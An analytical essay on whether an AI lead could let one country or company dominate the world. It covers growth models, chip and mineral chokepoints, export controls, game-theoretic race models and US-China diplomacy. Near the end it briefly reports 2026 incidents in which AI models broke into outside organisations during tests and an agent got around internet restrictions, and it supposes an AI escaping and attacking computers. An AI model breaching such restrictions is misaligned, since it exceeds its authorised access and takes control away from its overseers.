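If a country with 25% of world output grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%, it will produce more than half of world output in about five years and 90% in about fourteen. By then its economy will be about 40 times its original size. The other countries' combined output will also have grown, by about half, and those with nuclear weapons will still have them.

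The result depends on how long the difference in growth rates lasts.

| Assumption | Leader passes half | Leader passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader grows 30% a year, others 3% | 5 years | 14 years |
| Others grow 15%, through trade and copying | 9 years | 27 years |
| Shortages hold the leader to 15%, others grow 3% | 10 years | 30 years |
| Others also reach 30%, three years after the leader | Never; its share stops at 40% | Never |

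The last row counts most against the dominance view. If rivals adopt the same technology a few years after the leader, the leader's share of the world economy rises and then levels off. If the economic lag were eight months, the upper estimate of the lag for the best Chinese AI models, even a leader whose output doubled every year would increase its share from 25% to only about 34% before the others matched its growth.

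Davidson avoids this problem by assuming that larger economies would grow faster. Once AI and robots can do the work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate keeps rising. In his simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. Suppose a leader has 60% of world output and the others together have 40%. By the time the leader has doubled its output, the others have grown by half, and the leader's share is 67%. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, its share is 86%.

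A leader that starts with less than half of world output is also at a disadvantage because of its size. Countries that trade freely grow as one large economy, so if the United States had 25% of world output and cut itself off, the other 75% could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. He thinks the United States might reach it alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Britain is a doubtful precedent, since it started with a very small share and, by the usual estimates, still produced less than a tenth of world output in 1870.

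### Robots that build robots

No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year for long, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. One widely cited estimate put AI's contribution to American output at about 1% over a decade. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) objects that this estimate in effect assumed AI would not improve beyond its 2023 abilities.

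The argument for much faster growth is that labour would no longer be scarce. A country can build more machines today, but it can't manufacture people to run them, so extra machines soon stop being useful. If AI could control robots well enough to do almost any physical job, factories could make the robots to staff new factories. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. They estimate that a $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could replace about five workers on $50,000 a year and pay for itself in under six months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot and a wage of $30 an hour, and calculates that the robot would pay for itself in six weeks.

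These payback times don't show how fast a whole economy could grow, because they value the robot's work at human wages. With millions of robots competing for the same jobs, the price of that work would fall. Binder's main calculation avoids this problem by counting physical goods. It uses the American government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity that an aluminium smelter needs. He replaces the human workers with robots and chips and calculates how fast such an economy could grow without new inventions. If it put everything it could into growth, its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

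Turning a lead in AI into economic dominance would require factories and robots that do not exist yet, so the start would be slow. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in two more. He writes that a two-year head start means four times the production, which is true once output doubles every year. While doubling still takes four years, the same head start makes the leader only 1.4 times as large as its rivals, who can see the new factories going up.

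The country with the best AI might also not be the fastest to expand its industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse think authoritarian states could expand more quickly, because they can ignore environmental rules and make their people consume less. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that such a state could lose the race to AGI but still become industrially dominant. China, which already makes roughly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, is the obvious candidate. An American lead in AI would then bring economic dominance only if China could not get similar AI soon afterwards.

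Shortages could slow either country. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect national AI capacity to follow an S-shaped curve, growing quickly until it runs into limits on chips, electricity, water or skilled staff. A country with plenty of chips may lack the electricity to run them. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid. This delay is mostly administrative, so a government that feared falling behind could shorten it. Binder thinks raw materials are a weaker limit, because mining is only about 1% of output and even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out, but he estimates that an economy running on solar and nuclear power could still double about every two years.

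### Trade, copying and investment abroad

Even a country with more than half of world output would lose a lot by ending trade with the rest of the world. No country makes every part of an advanced chip, for example. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of the total, and if its economy was doubling every few months, it would soon recover. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to end trade to get better terms. His argument is sound if growth is that fast, but a government would find ending trade much less attractive if recovery took ten years instead of one.

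Davidson finds one objection most convincing, which Hanson also stressed: other countries could copy the leader's technology. Copying is part of how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. To prevent it, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. It might keep an AI's parameters secret, but it could hardly stop a foreign buyer from taking a robot apart.

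A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that secrets would leak much less once AI had replaced a company's staff, because no human employees would be left to talk and no human spy could get hired. The commenter thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone if others didn't attack it or impose a strong embargo. This is a reasonable point about research secrets, but it doesn't help with goods that the leader sells, and a small country would have to sell a great deal to pay for what it couldn't make.

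Foreign investment would spread the technology too. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn the most by combining their AI with these foreign resources. Davidson gives the example of American AI teaching German workers to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to provide the AI, the German firms might keep most of the profit, but a single American supplier could take most of it.

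American companies might later buy the German factories. The output would still count as German, but much of the income would go to Americans. The German government could tax or seize these factories, so they would give the United States less power than factories at home.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely to happen if the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The members of such a bloc would have a reason to distrust each other, because if 51 of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent this.

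### Claims on unused resources

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take things that nobody owns yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention mineral rights, sites for power plants, very broad patents, and solar farms on the high seas or in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a far larger economy than everyone else.

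Davidson argues that a country with 60% of world output would become dominant if it could take 90% of the resources in space, though he is unsure whether being first brings that kind of advantage. Even if each country took only a share equal to its share of output, the timing would matter. A country that had reached 90% of world output through better technology would lose its lead once the technology stopped improving and others caught up, but it could keep that lead if it had also taken 90% of the solar system's resources.

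The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space. A treaty might not restrain a country with 90% of world output, but other countries would have reason to object long before it reached that share.

### Whether one company could take the market

A market tends towards monopoly when a product costs a lot to develop and little to supply to each extra customer. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, argue that the market for AI models has this tendency, because developers have to pay for compute, data and scarce specialists before they can sell anything. If developing models costs $10 billion a year and serving each customer costs $50 a year, a company with 200 million customers breaks even by charging each of them $100 a year, while one with 20 million has to charge $550. The larger company may also improve faster, because it can learn from more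 customers' requests where its model fails.

If these effects are strong enough, the market can "tip", meaning customers and investors move to one company and its rivals can't recover. Korinek and Vipra also worry about AI companies combining with their suppliers or the businesses that sell to consumers. Google already designs AI chips, rents out computing power, trains models and builds them into its search engine and phones. A rival that lacks one of these may have to buy it from Google or another competitor.

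So far, competition has been fierce. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a summary of their paper, notes that a company only 17 months old had reached the top, and that prices behaved as if sellers of nearly identical products were undercutting each other. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of GPT-4's output. In August 2025 it charged $10 for the same amount from GPT-5, a much better model. The cost of an answer fell less, because newer models often produce a lot of reasoning first, which customers also pay for.

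Customers also divide their business among many suppliers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, the largest provider had 19% of usage in July 2026 and every other provider had less than 16%, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. These figures overstate how freely customers switch, because they leave out anyone who pays for a single chatbot, and people use OpenRouter to avoid depending on one supplier.

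Low prices today don't rule out a monopoly later. In the example above, if two companies with identical models undercut each other until they charged $50, neither would recover any of its $10 billion. Investors might fund this for years, but one company could eventually give up, and the other could then raise its prices. It couldn't raise them very far if customers had a free open-weight model only six months behind. Winning the market once and then collecting the profits is also harder in AI than in most software, because every answer uses compute and a developer has to keep paying for new models to stay ahead.

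AI companies' current revenues are small compared with the world economy. An AI business with sales of $100 billion a year would have revenue equal to less than 0.1% of world output. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, equal to less than 0.4%, most of it from advertising.

AI that replaced workers could earn far more. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a similar fraction might one day pay for AI labour. A company that got a tenth of that would have more than seven times Walmart's revenue. But if competing companies offered to do a $50,000 job for $1,000, most of the money would stay with the employers. A company would need something close to a monopoly on the best AI to collect much of what workers earn now.

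Davidson considers whether such a monopolist could outgrow the world by itself. It would control nearly all of the world's best cognitive labour, but it would also need factories. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, which was his original estimate for the period after AGI, it would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. Its rivals would probably have comparable AI long before then, and its government would have strong reasons to step in. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world this way, but he now finds it more plausible than he first did because AI might design much faster ways of building things.

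### Who controls the supply chain

The companies that sell AI depend on suppliers that have far fewer competitors than they do. Akimitsu compares the layers of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is:

index = 10,000 × the sum of the squared market shares.

Four equal companies give an index of 2,500, and a single seller gives 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

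| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models (on OpenRouter) | 19%, one company | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies together | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC of Taiwan | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100%, ASML of the Netherlands | about 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | 79%, China | 6,241 |
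| Rare-earth processing | 90%, China | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply from finished AI services towards raw materials. The increase is uneven, since the highest figure is for ASML's machines, in the middle of the chain, and copper mining scores only 1,206. The table also measures the upper layers by company but the minerals by country, and a country may have many competing refineries. Measured by country, AI models look concentrated too. Chinese organisations released 48% of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample and American ones 41%, which gives an index of at least 4,000. Figures by country are more useful to a government worried about being cut off, because one order from Beijing can stop exports from every refinery in China.

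The chokepoints in the AI supply chain are in several countries, so no leader in AI controls the whole chain. An American company may have the best model and still depend on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories, South Korean memory and Chinese gallium.

### How control of chips becomes leverage

A government gains leverage when buyers have no alternative to its country's suppliers. It usually threatens to cut off supply rather than raise the price. Akimitsu shows that a small rise in the price of an input raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.01% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would make the chip only 0.01% more expensive, but a factory without gallium could not make the chip at all. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price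 outside China rose sharply. China suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce.

The United States uses the same kind of leverage with chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The rules also apply to many foreign factories because they use American tools and software. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. American officials can therefore restrict a supply chain that is largely outside their country, but only as long as the Netherlands, Taiwan and others cooperate.

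The effect of these controls is hard to isolate because Washington has changed them several times, smugglers have evaded them, and nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. There is some evidence that they have hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on high-end chips, not a lack of money. The controls may explain part of the sevenfold American advantage in AI compute, although American companies have also spent far more on compute.

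The controls have not widened the gap between released American and Chinese models or kept Chinese models out of the market. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. That share is weak evidence of how many chips China has, because anyone can run those models on American hardware. A shortage of chips might matter much more if AI did most AI research or ran most factories.

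Governments have started to control models as well as chips. Binder mentions that the American government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release. Such controls are closer to what Davidson thinks a bloc would need to outgrow its rivals, but they would also drive away American companies' foreign customers, who might turn to Chinese models.

This kind of leverage weakens as buyers find other suppliers. China has only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the metal, so its leverage comes from refineries, which other countries could also build. Western companies could extract gallium at alumina plants they already run. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times the gallium the world now produces. ASML's machines would be much harder to replace, because the company and its partners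 spent more than 20 years developing them. Export controls on chips would therefore matter most if AI transformed industry within the next several years. If that took decades, as people who hold the diffusion view expect, China would have time to build its own supply chain, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so.

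## How fear of a single winner drives countries and companies to race

The belief that one winner will rule the world can give everyone who expects to lose a reason to hurry, much as American chip controls gave China a strong reason to make its own chips. This applies even to a government or company that doesn't want to rule anyone, because it is afraid of whoever would rule instead. Its hurry then alarms the others. The belief doesn't have to be true to cause a race, so a race could do great harm even if AI never lets anyone overcome nuclear deterrence or outgrow the rest of the world.

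### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this reasoning into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took.

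A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A team that expects the winner to rule the world, and dreads being ruled by its rival, has an e close to 1.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows how able it or its rival is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. Now one team cuts its safety by one percentage point. Its chance of winning rises by about one point, which is worth 0.01 to it. In the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, it now has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which costs it 0.005. So the cut pays, and the other team has the same reason to make one. With n teams,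 they stop cutting when

s = µ ÷ (en),

or at full precautions if this comes to more than 1. In the example, s is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team still wins half the time, so its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Both teams would be better off if both returned to full precautions, but neither gains by doing so alone.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to this case and three others.

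| Case | Risk if no team knows any team's ability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Less enmity (e) always makes the race safer. So does a larger µ, which means ability counts for more and teams gain less by skimping on safety. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak one that took big risks. For example, with e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

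Oddly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their abilities. A team that learns it is weak cuts more corners to compensate. When everyone's ability is public, the strongest team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, with s equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. In the table's top row, the average lead is a third, so the winner takes on average only a third of the possible precautions. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument when he asks for a two-year lead so that America can stop to check its AI. The formula also implies that a near tie is the most dangerous position, and the leading developers' released models are often nearly tied.

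### What later models change

The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure µ or e, and some of the results depend on the model's rules. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, loosens two of these rules. Luck can influence who wins, so a tiny advantage no longer guarantees victory, and the losers' AI can do harm too. With enough luck, public knowledge of abilities is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that find they are far apart relax and only those that find they are close race harder. Letting the losers' AI do harm raises the risk, partly because weak teams take the fewest precautions and partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

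According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads the industry as a whole to put more into speed and less into safety. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can happen because a firm that drops out doesn't stop the others from getting there.

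Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team chooses its level of safety only once. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the choice over many rounds, so a developer that ignores precautions half the time runs half the risk of a setback that it would if it always ignored them. Repeated rounds let rivals respond to each other, and a firm might take precautions as long as the other firm does.

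*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies when two firms that can each stop development for good would do so. If another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2% but carry a 1% risk of ending the whole industry, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 3%, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because stopping alone would leave it facing much the same danger with lower profits.

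When each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop before the risk gets far out of proportion to the profit. When firms take longer to find out, one that stops may fall too far behind before its rival follows, so both can keep racing even toward certain disaster. If each firm thinks the other is fairly likely to be the kind that never stops, neither ever does. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because when firms trust each other only moderately, it gives each a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

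A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster is possible only when the best AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing no longer sustains itself, but matching each other's restraint does. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Talk of an unavoidable race could therefore help cause one. In both papers, a disaster harms firms only by ending their profits, so firms that also cared about other people would find it easier to hold back.

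*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. By its estimate, three racing labs would take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the same limit on research, chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

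Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of competition so that his labs race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. He uses the model to estimate how much each of two causes contributes to the race. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the risk it creates. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. That share falls to 65% if he averages over the order in which he removes the two causes, and to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

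Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the two models involve sharing different information. Knowing how far ahead a rival is can make a team desperate, whereas having the rival's methods removes the gap. Real companies publish late and selectively, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

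### What people do in simulated races

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

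The experiment did not confirm the researchers' hypotheses. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

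The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment leaves out the shared danger that makes an AI race worrying. It supports the modest claim that people copy a reckless rival.

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually raced, and often told governments that safety came first while neglecting it themselves. American companies sided with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese one. Players stole AI models or research secrets in nearly every game. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so those games had no single winner.

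Players found it hard to cooperate, and usually managed it only when governments stepped in. Agreements they drafted in a hurry near the end often broke down, sometimes leading to cyberattacks or fighting. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate, and the best ones came when they built trust over years and then agreed on a treaty with strict inspections.

Some of this follows from the rules, which make companies race ahead unless governments act early. The game is also partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The findings rest on the recollections of three people who ran the games, and only 17 of the 43 games have written records. The final outcome usually depended on a roll of the dice. The games are more useful for showing how an agreement might fail than for estimating how likely a race is. For instance, the players' failure to agree under time pressure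 is a reason for governments to start negotiating early.

### Whether the United States and China are in the same race

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government says it is racing for global dominance in AI and compares this to the space race. It argues that having the largest "AI ecosystem" would let a country set standards and gain economic and military benefits, which is a large prize but well short of ruling the world. Mateusz recounts that a commission that advises Congress on China had already gone further and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first.

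American companies have encouraged this way of thinking. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that one peril of regulating AI was that China "or somebody else makes faster progress". The claim may be true, but a company that wants fewer rules has an obvious interest in making it, which is a reason to ask for evidence.

Donald Trump has kept to the action plan's language. On 29 September 2026 he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The voluntary accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits, but as Gan points out, it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

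By contrast, China's president, Xi Jinping, said in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI should not belong to a single dominant country, and called its development a "symphony of international cooperation" instead of a "solo performance", according to dwealth.news' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?*. China has since set up an AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai with 29 countries taking part, and has promised AI training for developing countries. Putin also warned against a monopoly in his 2017 remarks. A country that is behind has good reason to object to a single winner, so such speeches are weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead.

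The two governments' actions are more alike. Both restrict technology exports to each other. The United States has restricted Chinese robots, routers and drones, and China responded with measures against American organisations and tighter controls on drone technology. According to dwealth.news, which cites a Reuters investigation, researchers linked to the Chinese military have used the outputs of American AI models to help train their own. This is serious military competition, but it doesn't show that China is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else.

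Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, takes up that distinction in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He accepts that the United States and China compete over AI but doubts that they are already racing to superintelligence, because there is little evidence that China's leaders are pursuing it to gain lasting dominance. He fears that American policy based on the assumption of such a race could start one. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI might at some point let a leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

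In early 2025, Mateusz similarly concluded that the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and seemed most interested in particular uses of it. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in a critique that the commission that wanted an American Manhattan Project had cited no evidence that China was seeking a decisive advantage. If the United States started such a project anyway, China might well respond with its own, which would make the commission's warning self-fulfilling.

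People who want America to race usually argue that China would race whatever the United States did. Their best evidence comes from companies such as Alibaba, whose chief executive has said that AGI is now its primary objective. The Chinese government could quickly take over a successful project, and a government planning to dominate others would not necessarily announce it. But Aschenbrenner, who argues strongly for an American lead, conceded in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet mobilised for the race when he wrote about what could happen "if and when" it did.

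The evidence from 2024 and early 2025 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese government's aims. It is much weaker evidence about the future, since a government can change its mind faster than a rival can build data centres. A country could reasonably prepare for that without announcing that it means to dominate. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such an announcement raises enmity. If two teams know each other's abilities and µ is 1, increasing enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a declared race would also make research more secretive and cooperation on safety between the two countries much harder.

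The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After Trump met Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

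An incident channel could help if one country's AI system escaped and attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. The channel would do less to slow the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, restraint depends on each side finding out quickly whether the other has stopped. A government can't take its rival's word for that, because the rival has a reason to lie, so it would need inspections or good spies.

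### How fear of one owner produced more contenders

The same fear has repeatedly led people to found new American AI companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which put much of the world's best AI research in one company. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December, they and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that intended to share its research.

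Within two years of starting OpenAI, its founders were afraid of each other. In September 2017, during talks about how to raise money and who would be in charge, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He said one of OpenAI's goals was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one, but they objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let him become a dictator himself if he chose to. Musk left the board in February 2018.

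These emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, are better evidence of the founders' motives than later speeches because the founders didn't write them for the public. But the founders were also bargaining over control of the company, and warning of dictatorship is a useful argument against whoever wants to run it.

OpenAI tried to address the race directly in its April 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model's terms, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards a responsible rival. The promise was weak because OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals were responsible, and would do so when it had the most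 to lose.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better to have developers who cared about safety among the leaders. Anthropic needed a great deal of money to stay among them, and the idea of a single winner helped it raise money. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" later. But by mid-2026, rivals were still overtaking each other's released models every few weeks.

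Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. He presented the company as an alternative to Google and OpenAI, and said he would have preferred a pause but did not think one was realistic.

Within eight years, people who feared that one company would control AGI had founded three more that were trying to build it. They also wanted money, scientific success and in some cases control, and some of them would probably have started AI companies without this fear. The new companies made a single owner less likely. But in the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, where e and µ are 1 and no team knows its own or any other team's ability, going from two teams to four raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%. Slowing down would now require trust between the companies' leaders, several of whom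 had started their companies because they distrusted each other.

### Whether companies can slow down

In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that he answered "I think so" and that Dario Amodei said he would prefer it as well. Amodei added that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

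A month later, Anthropic dropped its own promise to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the 2013 model's prediction that, when everyone knows how good the others are, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic could argue that stopping alone would do little good, and Gan's results partly support that argument. In his model, when one lab slows down, the others also slow down, but by less.

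That summer, however, companies paused without waiting for one another. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped most work on its most capable models. It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

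The 2026 pauses show that companies can sometimes stop despite competition. But each pause followed an embarrassing failure, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so the companies were protecting themselves as well as everyone else. A pause is much harder to justify to investors when the danger is years away and would fall on everyone, while a rival gains the ground the company gives up. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence about how companies would respond to that kind of danger.

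On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to an ANI report, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Hassabis and Musk also voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development.

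Nobody in this group promised to develop AI more slowly. The letter asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and the companies' firm promises were about giving outsiders access. Amodei's company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his essay. The release is consistent with his view that companies should slow down together, but it also shows that the essay alone changed little.

Whether evaluators could lead to a slowdown depends on how companies respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its best models for a long time, because it can build a large lead before its rival reacts. Evaluators inside each company would shorten that delay if they could tell others what they saw. Gan is more pessimistic about audits, and calculates that making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety would still leave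 a 54% chance of catastrophe. But in his model, each lab picks one speed and keeps to it, so none can slow down in return for another's restraint. If companies would match each other's restraint, monitoring is more useful than his model suggests.

Two firms can monitor each other more easily than the whole industry can monitor itself. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that a general slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. The Chinese developers have promised nothing. Critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. That is a real danger, because a limit on everyone's speed would also slow anyone trying to catch up. But a binding limit would need a government to enforce it, and two weeks after Amodei's essay Trump said the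 United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

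## How much power the heads of AI companies hold and who can check them

A few people already make decisions about AI that affect almost everyone, though none of them rules a country and nobody has built superintelligence. Some critics think this is too much power, whatever AI becomes later.

Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, told The Economist in December 2026 that history will be "stunned" by the authority that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk hold, the Hindustan Times reports. He thinks companies can no longer moderate AI by themselves, so governments must step in. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei* adds that he spoke of a culture of impunity among technology executives. Amodei shares some of this unease. In February 2026 he said that power had gathered "almost overnight" and "almost by accident".

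A court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while Bill Gates ran it. Weise reports in *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates* that he conceded this history and his wealth might make him a flawed messenger. He also told her that executives who worry about AI in private keep quiet in public because they need to raise money. That is plausible, but nobody else can check what people told him in private.

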